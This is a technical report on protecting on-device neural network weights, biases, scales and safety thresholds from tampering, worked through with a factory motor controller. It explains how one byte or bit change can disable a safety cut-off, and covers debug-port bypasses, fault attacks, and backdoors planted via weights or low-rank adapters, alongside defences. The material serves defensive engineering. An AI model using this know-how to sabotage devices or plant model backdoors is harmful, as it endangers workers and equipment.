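# Hardware protection of deployed model weights against tampering on edge devices

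## What has to be protected, and from whom

An edge device runs a neural network on its own chip, whereas older designs sent the data to a server. Sensors, pumps, cameras and robots can all work this way. The network's output depends on its weights, the numbers produced by training. The device's behaviour also depends on limits that its maker stored beside the weights, such as the score at which an alarm goes off. Both are ordinary bytes in memory, so anyone who can write to that memory can change the device's behaviour without changing its program.

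To guard against tampering, chip makers offer storage that software cannot rewrite, checks at start-up, and circuits that refuse some memory accesses while the device runs. The hard case is when hostile code is already running on the chip, perhaps because of a bug in the networking software, and the hardware must still stop it from changing the weights and the limits.

The smallest edge devices use a microcontroller, a small computer on one chip that usually has its own flash memory for storage and SRAM for working memory. Tan, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, cite an estimate of almost 100 billion deployed devices with Arm's Cortex-M, the most widely used 32-bit family. They also analyzed 1,797 real firmware samples (firmware is the program that a device's maker installs on it) and found that most of them seldom use the security hardware the chips already have. A good part of the problem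 is therefore that existing protection is not switched on. Four fifths of the samples run on chips from one vendor, Nordic, so the finding may not carry over to every industry.

### A motor controller with a small network

Suppose a motor controller on a factory floor has a microcontroller that reads a vibration sensor on the motor's housing, and a small network turns each stretch of readings into an anomaly score between 0 and 1. If the score passes 0.80, the controller opens a relay and cuts the power. *Michscan* (2025), a paper on checking small networks for tampering, lists anomaly detection and predictive maintenance among the established uses of neural networks, so such a device would be ordinary. Tampering that lowers the score can leave a failing motor running until it breaks or hurts someone, while tampering that raises it can stop a healthy motor and the production line.

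The network stores its weights as 8-bit integers to save space and time. Converting a network to such small integers is called quantization, and Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification*, which covers a common software package for running models on devices, gives the rule:

real value = (integer code − zero point) × scale

For weights, the zero point is always 0 and the codes run from −127 to 127. With a scale of 0.01, the code 50 stands for a weight of 0.50. Either all the weights in a layer share one scale, or the weights that feed each output share one. To compute an output, the processor subtracts the input's zero point from each input code, multiplies the result by the matching weight code, adds up the products, and adds a bias, which is a constant for that output. The bias is a 32-bit integer whose scale is the input scale times the weight scale, so it can be added directly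 to the sum. The processor then rescales the total to 8 bits and passes it to the next layer.

The damage from a changed bit depends on these details. If the lowest bit of the code 50 flips, the weight goes from 0.50 to 0.51, which will hardly affect the network. If the top bit flips, the code becomes −78 and the weight −0.78. A bias can change by much more. With an input scale of 0.05, its unit is 0.0005, and a flip of bit 24, counting from zero, shifts the sum by more than 8,000 in a layer whose outputs may span a few units. That output then sticks at one end of its range whatever the sensor reads. A changed scale alters the effect of every weight in its block, although each weight code is still correct. Protecting the 8-bit codes but not the biases and scales therefore leaves the model seriously vulnerable.

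### The path of one weight

In *Using PSA Security Toolbox to protect ML on the edge*, written for Arm, Vakulenko (2020) explains that constrained devices store the model as a data structure inside the firmware, while more capable ones may store it as a file. The motor controller's weights are part of its firmware, in on-chip flash. An attacker who rewrites a weight there changes every later score, even after a restart, until someone reinstalls the firmware.

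Some devices copy the weights from flash into SRAM at start-up, because the processor can read SRAM at full clock speed. The network then uses the SRAM copy. Any change to that copy disappears when the power goes off, so an engineer who later inspects the flash will find nothing wrong. Larger edge chips keep big models in DRAM, a separate chip on the board, connected by wiring that a person can reach. Even a microcontroller can have this problem. *Enabling Large Neural Networks on Tiny Microcontrollers with Swapping* (2021) describes a way to run networks too large for the chip's memory by moving data out to an SD card, and acknowledges that an adversary could read or corrupt that data by tapping the card or the lines leading to it.

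The weight moves from memory to a register in the processor. A physical disturbance at that moment can change the value in use while every stored copy remains correct, and researchers have measured such attacks on real chips. The processor then multiplies and adds, and writes the intermediate results back to SRAM. An attacker whose code can write to this part of SRAM has less reason to tamper with the weights, because that code can overwrite the final score directly.

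The controller then compares the network's score with a threshold. In LiteRT's format, a score between 0 and 1 has a scale of 1/256 and a zero point of −128, so the limit of 0.80 is stored as the single byte 77. Suppose the controller cuts the power when the score is greater than this byte. The highest code a score can reach is 127, so if an attacker raises the stored limit to 127, the controller will never cut the power again, even with a perfect network and untouched weights. The attacker has to change only one byte, not thousands of weights, so the threshold needs at least as much protection as the weights.

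Finally, the processor sets an output pin and the relay opens. Code that controls the pin can hold the relay closed regardless of the score. STMicroelectronics' microcontroller guide, *Introduction to security for STM32 MCUs* (2026), also lists both ends of this path as targets, where an attacker can modify sensor data or divert output meant for the actuators.

Attacking the pin is much easier than altering the weights, but an attacker may still prefer the weights for two reasons. A change in flash survives a restart, while hostile code in SRAM may not. Altered weights can also be harder to detect. A relay held closed fails the first routine test, but a network with a few altered weights can pass that test and miss only one kind of fault. In their systematic review, *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026) single out backdoors because the model behaves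 normally on ordinary inputs and misbehaves on those the attacker has chosen.

### Integrity, and what it rests on

Data has integrity if nobody has changed it without authority, and confidentiality if nobody has read it without authority. Integrity has to allow authorized changes because the maker of the motor controller will want to install a better model one day, and a scheme that made this impossible would leave the old model's mistakes in place.

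The basic tool for checking integrity is a cryptographic hash function, which turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length digest (256 bits for the common SHA-256). In practice, changing even one bit of the data produces a different digest. The motor controller could store the digest of its weights, recompute it at start-up and compare the two. This would detect errors from a worn-out flash cell, but not tampering by an attacker who can write to flash, because the attacker could also replace the stored digest with one that matches the altered weights. STMicroelectronics describes the same attack on firmware, in which the attacker replaces the expected hash with the hash of the malware.

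A signature lets the device detect altered weights. The developer computes a digest of the weights, signs it with a private key, and ships the signature with the model. The device checks the signature with the matching public key, which can't be used to create signatures. Hostile code on the device can't steal the private key because the key never left the developer. An attacker can still try to replace the public key on the device with their own and sign the altered weights with the matching private key. The developer could sign the public key with another key, but the public key that verifies that signature would then need protection too.

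The regress has to end at a root of trust, the code and data that all later checks rely on and that nothing else on the device checks. On a microcontroller this is typically a small piece of start-up code and a public key, or a digest of one. Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi (2026), in *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity*, object that attackers can extract keys from a chip's permanent memory by probing or optical inspection. This is a serious objection for secret keys, but a public key can be read without harm and only has to stay unchanged, which is why makers can put it in memory whose bits change in only one direction.

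The root of trust is part of the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a stated guarantee to hold. If the guarantee is that the motor controller computes with the weights its developer signed, the trusted computing base includes the start-up code, the routines that check the signature, the circuits that protect the key, and any software that could write to the weights after the check. On a chip without internal barriers, any of the firmware could write to them. Barriers reduce the amount of software that can, though perhaps by less than one would hope. TrustZone-M, Arm's hardware division of a microcontroller into a secure and a non-secure world, provides a single secure environment that all secure-world software shares. Tan and colleagues point out that Trusted Firmware-M, a software package for this secure world, alone has more than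 117,000 lines of code.

A valid signature also doesn't show that the model was trustworthy when the developer signed it. In *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection*, Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues (2026) assume an adversary who plants a backdoor during training or distribution. If the backdoor is planted before signing, every check on the device will pass.

### Four attackers

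Whether a given protection holds depends on who is attacking. Four cases cover most of the evidence.

| Attacker | What it can reach on the motor controller | What can remain out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised application code, for instance through a bug in the network software | All memory and peripherals open to the application; with no barriers, the whole chip | Memory that the hardware reserves for privileged code |
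| Compromised privileged code, such as the operating system | The settings of the memory barriers, and so everything in its own world, usually including the means to rewrite flash | The secure world of TrustZone-M; memory that no software can rewrite |
| A person with brief physical access | Connectors, sensor wires, external memory; the full chip if the debug port is open | On-chip memory behind a closed debug port, unless the visitor brings a prepared fault attack |
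| A laboratory with its own copies of the device | Stored data, signals inside the chip, the computation as it runs | The developer's private key, which is not on the device |

According to a guide from STMicroelectronics, the vast majority of attacks are software attacks, because they need little more than a personal computer, work from a distance, and can be repeated on many devices. The hostile code may enter through a weak update procedure, an overflow in a communication routine or an untrustworthy library, and it may be only a few tens of bytes long. Once it runs, it can change the device's configuration and disable protections.

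Firmware rarely separates application code from privileged code. Cortex-M chips can run code in a privileged or an unprivileged mode, and many have a memory protection unit (MPU), which allows or refuses each access according to rules for each memory region. If the developer runs everything in privileged mode, a bug anywhere is a bug in privileged code. *We just did not have that on the embedded system* (2025), a study of security competitions on microcontrollers, found that no team in either of two years had separated the modes, and that 19 of 22 participants did not know the chips could do it. Competitors are not professional firmware engineers, but the study also cites an analysis of real firmware in which less than 2% had such separation. On most devices in the field, then, an attacker who takes over application code also has privileged access, so the first two rows of the table describe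 the same attacker.

The debug port should be closed to anyone who has brief access to the device. An open port gives anyone who can connect to it access to the processor registers, flash and SRAM. Closing it does not protect the wires that carry sensor data to the chip. *Breaking TinyML* (2026) assumes an attacker who bypasses the sensor and feeds digital signals straight into the chip, and who may be unable to read or change the firmware. Even perfect protection of the weights would not stop this attack.

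Costs rise steeply from there. STMicroelectronics puts the cost of equipment at thousands to tens of thousands of dollars for board-level attacks, which leave the chip intact, and at more than $100,000, often millions, for attacks on the opened silicon. Hommes and colleagues draw a similar boundary for fault injection, which causes errors in a chip by physically disturbing it. Lasers require an opened chip and specialised instruments, whereas voltage glitches and electromagnetic pulses are affordable and leave the package closed. Their attacker works out the fault in advance on a bought copy of the board. An attacker can therefore combine the last two rows, preparing for weeks in a laboratory and then making a short visit to the target.

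The chip maker's guide also argues that a physical attack is usually profitable only if it reveals a way to attack many devices remotely. This assumes the attacker wants money. A saboteur who wants one particular motor to fail only needs to compromise one device.

### Why secrecy is a different problem

Much of the research on protecting models at the edge aims to prevent copying rather than tampering. Tsiatsikas and colleagues selected 17 papers on attacks and 44 on defences (61 in total, though their introduction gives 71). About a quarter of the attack papers and about half of the defence papers concern model theft. Only two of the 17 attacks are on integrity, and both target phone apps.

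Those counts probably understate how much work on tampering exists. The review's search terms were mainly phrases such as "on-device inference" and "mobile AI", and the two papers it files under physical attacks both deal with leaked information. Hommes and colleagues, who work in hardware security, list 17 earlier entries on physical fault attacks against neural networks, and all but two concern attacks meant to cause wrong outputs. People who build model protection may not read the hardware security literature.

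The emphasis on theft has a commercial cause. Models are expensive to train, and *Amulet* (2025) notes that devices often store them unencrypted, where an attacker can extract them. Theft hurts the company that would pay for the protection, whereas tampering with a motor controller first hurts the factory that uses it.

Defences against theft do not carry over to tampering, because protecting only some of a network's layers can hinder a thief but still leave the network open to sabotage. SecureQNN, one of the systems in the review, ranks layers by how much effort a thief would need to retrain them, then puts the most valuable ones in the secure world and leaves the rest outside. This is sensible against theft, since a thief who copies the exposed layers still has to retrain the others, but a saboteur needs write access to only one layer. Secrecy is also not required for integrity. A maker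 could publish the motor controller's weights without making them easier to replace, provided that the device refuses any version without a valid signature. Secrecy does help a little, because an attacker who can read the weights can work out which ones are worth changing.

Encryption can keep an attacker from reading weights without protecting them from changes, though even specialists sometimes treat it as protection against both. *Enabling Large Neural Networks on Tiny Microcontrollers with Swapping* claims that encrypting the data on the SD card keeps it both confidential and intact. *Tessera* (2026), a design for streaming encrypted weights into an edge accelerator, by contrast acknowledges that an attacker with physical write access to the DRAM could flip bits encrypted with its cipher and corrupt the decrypted weights without detection.

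## Write-once and write-protected storage

Encryption does not stop an attacker from changing stored data, so a device also needs some memory that the attacker cannot write to. This memory must hold at least the root of trust, and if it is large enough, it can also hold the weights and the limits.

MITRE's *CWE-1282*, an entry in a public catalogue of security weaknesses, covers devices that store data their designers assume will never change, such as the first start-up code or a "write-once" setting, in memory that can be reprogrammed in the field. In the entry's example, an attacker can overwrite a stored digest. MITRE recommends using read-only memory, fuses or other one-time programmable (OTP) memory instead. These resist writing in different ways, which affects what a maker can store in them.

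### What stops a write

Mask ROM stores bits in the chip's wiring. The factory sets them when it prints the circuit onto the silicon through patterned masks, and the chip has no circuit for changing them. Chip makers typically use mask ROM for the first code that runs at start-up. A device maker that buys finished chips can't put its own model in mask ROM unless it orders a custom chip.

Programming a fuse breaks a conducting link, while programming an antifuse turns an insulator into a conductor. *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* (2025) describes an older kind of fuse, the laser fuse, which the factory cuts before it packages the chip. A device maker can program antifuses electrically after buying the chip to store its own data. Each bit can change only once, but the direction varies. Bits in Microchip's one-time-programmable (OTP) memory start at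 0 and can change to 1, whereas the Ameba AIoT documentation for a family of wireless chips describes antifuse bits that start at 1 and can only change to 0.

OTP memory is small. Raspberry Pi's RP2350 microcontroller has 8 kB of it, according to the company's *Understanding RP2350’s security features* (2025). The STM32N6, a microcontroller with a built-in neural network accelerator, has 12,032 bits, or about 1.5 kB, according to *OTP mapping (OTP)*, a copy of part of its manual.

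Sources differ on how antifuse cells store data. Raspberry Pi describes the cells as storing data "as a charge", like flash. The title of *Extraction of Secrets* refers instead to dielectric breakdown, in which a voltage permanently damages a thin insulating layer. The second account is more plausible, since Raspberry Pi also calls programming irreversible. The difference matters for permanence because charge can leak away or be removed by light, while a broken insulator is much harder to restore.

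Flash cells, by contrast, are made to be rewritten. A cell holds its bit as trapped electric charge, which the chip can remove and replace many thousands of times. A lock on flash is a setting that stops the memory's control circuit from writing or erasing a region. If no command can clear the setting, the lock is permanent, but the cells themselves are still physically rewritable.

Microchip's *Permanent Regions* describes two uses of such a lock. A developer can make a region of flash one-time programmable, which keeps the firmware from changing, or mark it as the immutable root of trust, which may hold code, data and keys. More than one party can create these regions, so a supplier could lock its start-up code before another company adds the application. The region definitions survive a chip erase only if someone has also programmed the configuration words that protect them.

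A weaker lock lasts until the next reset. Start-up code sets it each time the device starts, and later software cannot remove it without restarting the chip. Some OTP memory also has this feature, which Raspberry Pi calls a soft lock. On the RP2350, resetting the OTP block to clear the lock also resets the processors, which returns control to the start-up code. For flash, this kind of lock allows updates, because the start-up code can install a new model before setting the lock. If the start-up code has a bug or skips the lock on some path, hostile code can write to the region until the next restart.

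| Storage | Typical capacity | Who sets the lock | What a chip erase or an open debug port can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask ROM | Enough for start-up code; more on a custom chip | The chip's factory | Nothing to the stored bits |
| Fuses and antifuses | About 1.5 kB on the STM32N6, 8 kB on the RP2350 | The chip maker or the device maker | Cannot restore a programmed bit; may be able to program unused ones |
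| Flash with a permanent lock | Up to most of the chip's flash, often hundreds of kB | Any party that programs the region before the lock is final | Nothing, if the lock's own settings are also protected |
| Flash locked until reset | The same | Start-up code, at every start | A debugger that halts the chip before the lock is set can write |

### Erase commands and debug ports

Many flash locks are designed to stop people from reading a chip and may do little to stop tampering. A common design lets anyone remove the lock by erasing the whole chip. This keeps the contents secret, but a saboteur who already has a copy of the motor controller's firmware can erase the chip, change a few weights in the copy and install it. To prevent this, the lock has to survive the erase command, as Microchip's permanent regions can.

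A worse design lets users erase one block at a time. *Microcontroller Readback Protection* (Khan, 2020), a paper for the security company NCC Group, describes this flaw in older chips of Microchip's PIC18F family. Erasing the start-up block also removed its protection but left the other blocks intact, so an attacker could load new code there to read everything else. A researcher used this method to extract the protected program from a card reader. Khan estimates that repeating such an attack takes a few minutes and less than $100 of equipment.

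Khan focused on reading the chip's contents, but an attacker has to replace code to do that. On a motor controller with this flaw, the same access would let an attacker replace the start-up code, or the weights if they occupied their own block. Microchip fixed the flaw in a later series, but the older chips were still on sale when Khan wrote.

NCC Group frequently saw products whose developers had software reassign the debug pins soon after start-up, believing that this closed the debug port. The pins usually return to their original function after a reset, so an attacker can connect before the software reassigns them. If the port is open, an attacker can also connect before start-up code sets a flash lock. Khan recommends closing the port with fuses or write-once bits inside the chip, which take effect without waiting for software.

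Restricting the debug port is less reliable than closing it. Nordic's nRF51 chips had a setting that stopped a debugger from reading flash directly but still let it control the processor's registers. A researcher used that control to make the processor read the flash, and copied all of it. The attack exposed the flash contents without altering them, but it shows why a maker should be wary of a lock that blocks direct reads while leaving the processor under someone else's control. Nordic fixed this in its next series.

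### A model is too big, but its digest is not

At 8 bits each, the weights of a small network with 22,600 parameters take about 23 kB, and those of one with 77,700 parameters take about 78 kB. Biases and scales add a little more.

IOActive (2025), a security company that studied the RP2350, describes its OTP memory as 64 pages of 64 rows, with 24 bits in each row. Eight of the 24 bits normally hold error-correction data, which leaves two bytes per row:

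64 × 64 × 2 bytes = 8,192 bytes

Raspberry Pi's product brief *RP2350* (2024) also lists the capacity as 8 kB and describes the memory as storage for keys. The memory could hold about 36% of the smaller network or 11% of the larger one. Giving up error correction would raise the total to 12,288 bytes, but that would still hold only about half of the smaller network and leave no room for keys and settings.

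A SHA-256 digest takes 32 bytes regardless of the model's size. It fills 16 rows, or a quarter of a page, and the whole memory could hold 256 digests. Even the STM32N6 has room for 47, counting the words its maker has reserved. A device can therefore keep its model in ordinary flash and a digest in OTP memory. Someone could still change the flash, but start-up code that recomputes the digest and compares it with the stored one will detect the change.

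If the device maker chooses to store a digest of the model itself in write-once memory, the device will accept only that model for the rest of its life. A stolen signing key won't help an attacker, because the device doesn't rely on a signature. But the maker can't correct the model either, so if it turns out to miss one kind of bearing fault, every motor controller in the field will keep missing it.

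If the maker stores the digest of its public signing key in write-once memory, the device can accept any model signed with the matching private key. This allows the model to be updated while the key that authorizes updates stays fixed. The RP2350 does this for firmware, with digests of signing keys in its OTP memory. The private key must stay secret for as long as the devices are in use, and an old model with a valid signature will still pass unless the device also keeps a version counter.

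For most products, fixing the key is better than fixing the model. Raspberry Pi notes that some jurisdictions legally require makers to be able to update devices in the field, so a model that cannot be updated may be illegal there. Fixing the model suits a device whose task will not change and whose maker can afford to replace the hardware.

Permanently locked flash avoids the size problem because it can hold the whole model. Microchip recommends it for devices that need no firmware updates, and says it eliminates the need for secure boot because there is no changed firmware to detect. That is reasonable if the locked region contains all the code the device runs, along with the weights and the limits. If only the weights are locked, hostile code elsewhere on the chip can still make the program read different weights from SRAM.

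The smaller permanent areas can hold the data used for verification. Microchip's *SAFLOCK Feature Use Cases* suggests using a lockable area on the company's 8-bit chips for signatures, checksums and code-signing certificates. A signature or checksum matches only one version of the data, so once it is locked, any changed version will fail the check. If a certificate is locked instead, the maker can still sign new versions, because the certificate identifies the signer.

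### Bits that change in one direction

Each bit in one-time programmable memory can change only once, but programming a byte usually changes only some of its eight bits. The rest can still be changed until someone locks the memory, so the name is slightly misleading.

Suppose the motor controller also has a temperature limit of 90 °C and stores it in OTP memory whose bits go from 0 to 1. In binary, 90 is 01011010 (0x5A in hexadecimal). Four of the bits are still 0. An attacker who can program the memory can set the one worth 32:

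01011010 → 01111010, or 90 → 122

The motor can now reach 122 °C (0x7A) before the controller cuts the power. The original limit, 90 °C, has four unset bits, so the stored limit can take 16 values, including the original. They range from 90 to 255, because setting a bit can only raise the number.

The same applies to the anomaly threshold from the previous section. The byte 77 is 01001101 in binary, and setting three more bits turns it into 127, the value at which the controller never acts on the score. Putting the threshold in write-once memory without locking it would still allow that attack.

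A maker can reduce the danger by storing the limit so that tampering can only lower it. If it stores 255 minus the limit, the temperature limit of 90 becomes 165. An attacker can still set bits, but each one raises the stored number and so lowers the actual limit. The motor may stop when it should not, but that is probably safer than overheating. On chips whose bits go from 1 to 0, storing the limit directly is safer, because clearing bits in the inverted value would raise the limit.

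Storing both forms exposes the change. The complement of 90 has every bit reversed:

value: 01011010 (90)  
complement: 10100101 (165)

In each position, either the value or its complement has a 1, and the other has a 0. To change a 0 to a 1 in either byte without detection, an attacker would also have to change the matching 1 in the other byte to a 0, which the memory does not allow. Any change therefore leaves at least one position with two 1s, which the program can find by comparing the two bytes.

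Storing each value with its complement takes twice the space and only detects a change. The device has still lost its correct limit and needs a safe fallback, such as refusing to start the motor. The comparison also has to run in code that the attacker can't alter. An attacker could also write a valid value and complement to a blank pair, since both of its bytes are still 0, which matters if the program ever looks there for a newer limit.

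Raspberry Pi recommends storing data alongside its complement in the RP2350's antifuses to make the data harder to read out. IOActive had found a way to read the antifuses with a focused ion beam, which shows pairs of bits together but does not easily show which bit of a pair is set. If every pair holds one 1 and one 0, the image reveals much less. The program can also compare the two copies to detect changes.

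For larger areas, a digest takes less room than a second copy. Open Se Cura, an open-source project for secure chips, describes a controller that divides OTP memory into partitions and can store an integrity digest for each. The digest is also stored in one-way bits, so an attacker might try to change the digest of the real model into the digest of an altered one.

In practice, an attacker can't make the stored digest match an altered model. About 128 of the 256 bits in a SHA-256 digest are 1, and the attacker can't clear any of them, so the altered model's digest would need a 1 in all of those positions. For a digest that is effectively random, the chance is about 1 in 2^128, far too small to overcome by trying different alterations. The attacker can still corrupt the stored digest so that the real model fails the check and the device won't start. A short limit is much easier to tamper with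 because almost any nearby number is also valid.

A page lock prevents all of these changes. On the RP2350, a hard lock permanently removes write access to a 128-byte page, and the maker can apply it separately to code in the secure and non-secure worlds of TrustZone-M. The lock bits are one-way, so an attacker who sets more of them can only add restrictions. According to *Struct PageLock0*, in the documentation for the open-source programming toolkit Embassy, the chip stores three copies of the lock settings and uses the majority value, so a single faulty copy has no effect.

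The maker still has to plan the memory layout because a lock covers a whole page. Values that the device must write later, such as counters, have to go on a different page from the limits. The maker should also lock empty slots for additional signing keys if the start-up code would accept a key written there.

### Weights built into the silicon

A custom chip can hold a whole model in mask ROM or in its logic. HC1, a chip from the Canadian company Taalas, holds Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Electronics For You describes the weights as part of a mask-ROM structure, so software cannot rewrite them. Taalas offers HC1 through a chatbot and an online service, so it is not an edge device in this report's sense, but it shows that the method works for a model about 100,000 times larger than the 77,700-parameter network.

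In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Taalas's announcement of the chip, Bajic argues for it on speed, cost and power. The company did not design it for security. The chip can't run a different model, and making one for a new model takes two months. Taalas also compressed the weights to 3 and 6 bits, which Bajic admits made the model somewhat worse than it is on a GPU.

HC1 is not completely fixed, either. It accepts low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust a model for a particular task. If W is one of the model's fixed weight matrices and x is its input, an adapter with matrices A and B changes the output from Wx to

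Wx + B(Ax)

For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, an adapter of rank 16 has 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many as the matrix. It can still cancel or redirect the matrix's response to 16 independent patterns in the input, which may well be enough for a backdoor. Anyone who can load an adapter can therefore change the model's behaviour without altering any of the 8 billion original weights, so adapters would need the same protection as weights in flash.

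*The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (Li, 2025) proposes a similar chip for edge devices. It replaces each general multiplier with a circuit that can multiply by only one number, the weight. To multiply by 0.375, for example, the circuit adds a quarter of the input to an eighth of it. Both fractions come from shifting the input's bits, which needs only wires, so one adder replaces a full multiplier. The weight is part of the circuit, not stored data that someone could overwrite.

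In Li's design, however, an ordinary processor does part of the computation. It turns text into the model's input, keeps the record of earlier words, works out how those words affect the next one and selects each word of the output. Hostile code on that processor can alter any of these steps. A small network for vibration data could run entirely on the custom chip, but its input would still come from a sensor and its score would be sent elsewhere for comparison.

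Li has not made the chip. A prototype on an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable logic, used a network with 16,384 weights. The hard-wired version needed 3.2 times as much logic as the FPGA had, while a conventional version of the same network used 21%. The conventional version can presumably reuse its multipliers, whereas the hard-wired one needs a separate circuit for every weight. Li concludes that the design needs a custom chip, for which the masks alone would cost $2 million to $3 million. Over 10,000 chips, the masks would add at least $200 to the cost of each, which is hard to justify for a motor controller.

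Li suggests the design for models that change every year or two, such as those for medical diagnosis, but concedes that models often change faster than that. A possible compromise is to keep some layers in rewritable memory so that the maker can adjust them. This would again let a saboteur tamper with the model, since one rewritable layer is enough to do so.

Some researchers have proposed protecting rewritable weights with a hardware module instead. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts what AI security needs most. The eighth most important need was a "tamper-proof secure weight module", tamper-resistant hardware that would guard a model's weights against theft or misuse.

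The idea comes from concern that states might try to steal advanced AI systems, and integrity is not its stated purpose. A module that controlled every write could also help prevent tampering, and unlike mask ROM it could allow updates, but the maker would have to trust the module's software and whoever had the authority to update it. The module is also only a proposal. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists robust protection against tampering among the problems that still need research, particularly when the attacker has the resources of a state. A motor controller would face weaker attackers, but the budget for protecting it would also be much smaller.

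### Permanence that failed

Even when code is stored in mask ROM, the instructions a processor runs can change. In 2021, engineers at Oxide Computer Company found an undocumented circuit in NXP's LPC55S69, a microcontroller with TrustZone-M. The circuit substitutes new instructions for selected parts of the ROM when the processor reads them, which lets NXP repair bugs after manufacture. Software could still write to the circuit after start-up, and so change what the processor ran without altering the ROM itself.

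The substitutions disappeared at the next reset, so the technique did not permanently alter the ROM. It was still serious because it needed only software and because programs rely on ROM routines being trustworthy. The circuit was not in the manual, so a device maker could hardly have guarded against it.

Physical attacks can change the stored bits. MITRE's *MID-064*, which recommends on-chip memory for important code and data, warns that determined attackers may open a chip and reset its security fuses. Flash is easier to alter because ultraviolet light can remove the charge that represents a bit.

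STM32F0 microcontrollers have three levels of protection, and the highest is supposed to close the debug port permanently. The chips store this setting in flash. In 2017, Obermaier and Tatschner opened the package and exposed the relevant cells to ultraviolet light, which lowered the protection to the middle level and reopened the port.

The chip stored the setting together with its complement, so the damage was detectable. But its designers had made the chip default to the middle level for any unrecognised value, so the attacker only needed to corrupt the setting. Keeping the port closed would have been safer. Khan explains that at the middle level, a timing flaw that Obermaier had also found let a debugger extract the flash contents one word at a time. An attacker with a full copy could then erase the chip and install an altered version.

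Anceau and colleagues went further in 2017 with a focused X-ray beam from a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very intense light. They aimed it at a microcontroller's flash, EEPROM (another rewritable memory) and RAM, and could corrupt a single transistor and change a program stored in flash. The effect lasted after the exposure ended, but heating the chip reversed it. Few attackers could get access to a synchrotron, and they would also have to take the motor controller there.

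## Secure boot and the check on the model at start-up

A digest in write-once memory protects a model only if some program checks the model against it, and an attacker who can replace that program can remove the check. Secure boot prevents this by starting the device in stages. Code in ROM checks the next program before running it, and that program checks the one after it.

### From the ROM to the application

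Espressif's *Secure Boot v2*, part of the documentation for a family of wireless microcontrollers, sets out a typical sequence. Before shipping the product, the maker signs two programs: the bootloader, which only starts the device, and the application, which does its actual work. The maker also programs a digest of its public key into fuses on the chip. Each signed program ends with a block that holds the signature and the public key. When the device starts, the following happens:

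1. The ROM code reads the fuse that turns secure boot on. If the maker never programmed that fuse, the chip starts without any of these checks.
2. The ROM code hashes the public key attached to the bootloader and compares the result with the digest in the fuses. An attacker's own key fails here.
3. The ROM code hashes the bootloader and uses the key to check its signature. If the check fails, the start-up stops.
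4. The bootloader checks the application in the same way. If the application fails, the bootloader looks for another correctly signed copy and stops if it finds none.
5. The bootloader runs the application.

Storing a digest instead of the key saves fuses, because one key type that Espressif supports takes 384 bytes and its digest takes 32. The key itself can be stored in ordinary flash because only the right key matches the digest.

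On the RP2350, the ROM code can check the application directly. Secure boot is optional, but a maker who turns it on cannot turn it off again. Raspberry Pi warns that programming the digest of the wrong key leaves the chip unable to run any code.

If the motor controller's weights are part of its application, secure boot already covers them. Rewriting one weight in flash changes the application's digest, so the controller won't start the next time it powers up. An attacker can still disable the controller this way, but can't make it start with altered weights.

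### Bringing the model into the check

A developer may prefer to keep the model outside the application, so that updating the model doesn't require a new program. The RP2350 chip supports this, since its boot ROM can divide flash into partitions and keep data separate from the main program (*Software on RP2350*, 2025).

Storing the model in its own partition is convenient but can leave it unprotected. Espressif describes signature blocks only for the bootloader and the application, so the model would presumably go unchecked unless the application checked it. Without that check, an attacker could rewrite every weight in the partition and secure boot would still succeed, because the bootloader and the application would be genuine.

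The simplest remedy is to put the model back inside the signed application. The alternative is a signed manifest, which lists the digest of every file in the model. The application contains the public key for the manifest, and an attacker can't swap that key because secure boot has already checked the application. The application checks the manifest's signature, recomputes each digest, and loads the model only if everything matches. It should finish these checks before parsing the model file, because a malformed file could exploit a bug in the parser.

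*BadEngram* (2026), a paper on planting backdoors in large language models, includes such a checker, which covers every file and rejects missing or additional ones. The paper's attack changes six blocks of weights that connect a memory table to the rest of the model but leaves the table unchanged, so a check on the table alone would find nothing wrong. In a test on a full-sized model, the checker accepted the original and flagged exactly the six altered blocks.

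For the motor controller, the equivalent mistake would be to sign the 8-bit weights and nothing else. Its manifest needs at least these entries:

| Entry | What it holds on the motor controller | What a change could do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The 8-bit codes, up to about 78 kB | Alter any score |
| Biases | One 32-bit integer per output of each layer | Fix an output at one end of its range |
| Scales and zero points | The numbers that relate codes to real values | Alter the effect of a whole block of correct weights |
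| Network description | The order, type and size of the layers | Make the program skip a layer or read the wrong bytes |
| Preprocessing constants | The numbers that prepare sensor readings for the network | Make a dangerous reading look normal |
| Thresholds | The anomaly limit of 77 and the temperature limit of 90 °C | Stop the controller from ever cutting the power |

Preprocessing constants are easy to forget because they often sit in the program and not in the model file. Suppose the controller subtracts the average vibration of a healthy motor from each reading and divides by the usual spread. With an average of 1.0 mm/s and a spread of 0.5 mm/s, a reading of 4.0 mm/s becomes

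(4.0 − 1.0) / 0.5 = 6

which is far outside the normal range. If an attacker changes the stored spread to 5.0, the same reading becomes

(4.0 − 1.0) / 5.0 = 0.6

and the network receives the signal of a healthy motor. Every weight is still correct.

One signature should cover the whole list of digests. If the developer signed each file separately, an attacker could combine a new set of weights with the preprocessing constants of an older model, and every signature would be valid. With six 32-byte digests and a 64-byte signature, the manifest takes up only 256 bytes, plus a version number.

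A manifest shared by all devices can't include values that differ between them, such as the sensor corrections that the factory measures on the production line. The maker can either sign these values separately for each device, including the chip's serial number so that nobody can reuse them on another device, or write them to OTP memory and lock the page.

### The gap between check and use

A valid signature applies to the bytes the device read during the check. If the device reads the same addresses later, it may get different bytes.

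The problem is clearest on chips with external flash. The RP2350 has no flash of its own, and IOActive notes that the chip either runs a program directly from a separate flash chip or first copies the program into its 520 kB of SRAM. Raspberry Pi's security guide describes an attacker who lets the microcontroller check the genuine flash chip and then switches the connection to a different one. The signature check passes, and the processor then fetches the attacker's code. The same switch would work on weights, which the processor rereads from flash for every new score.

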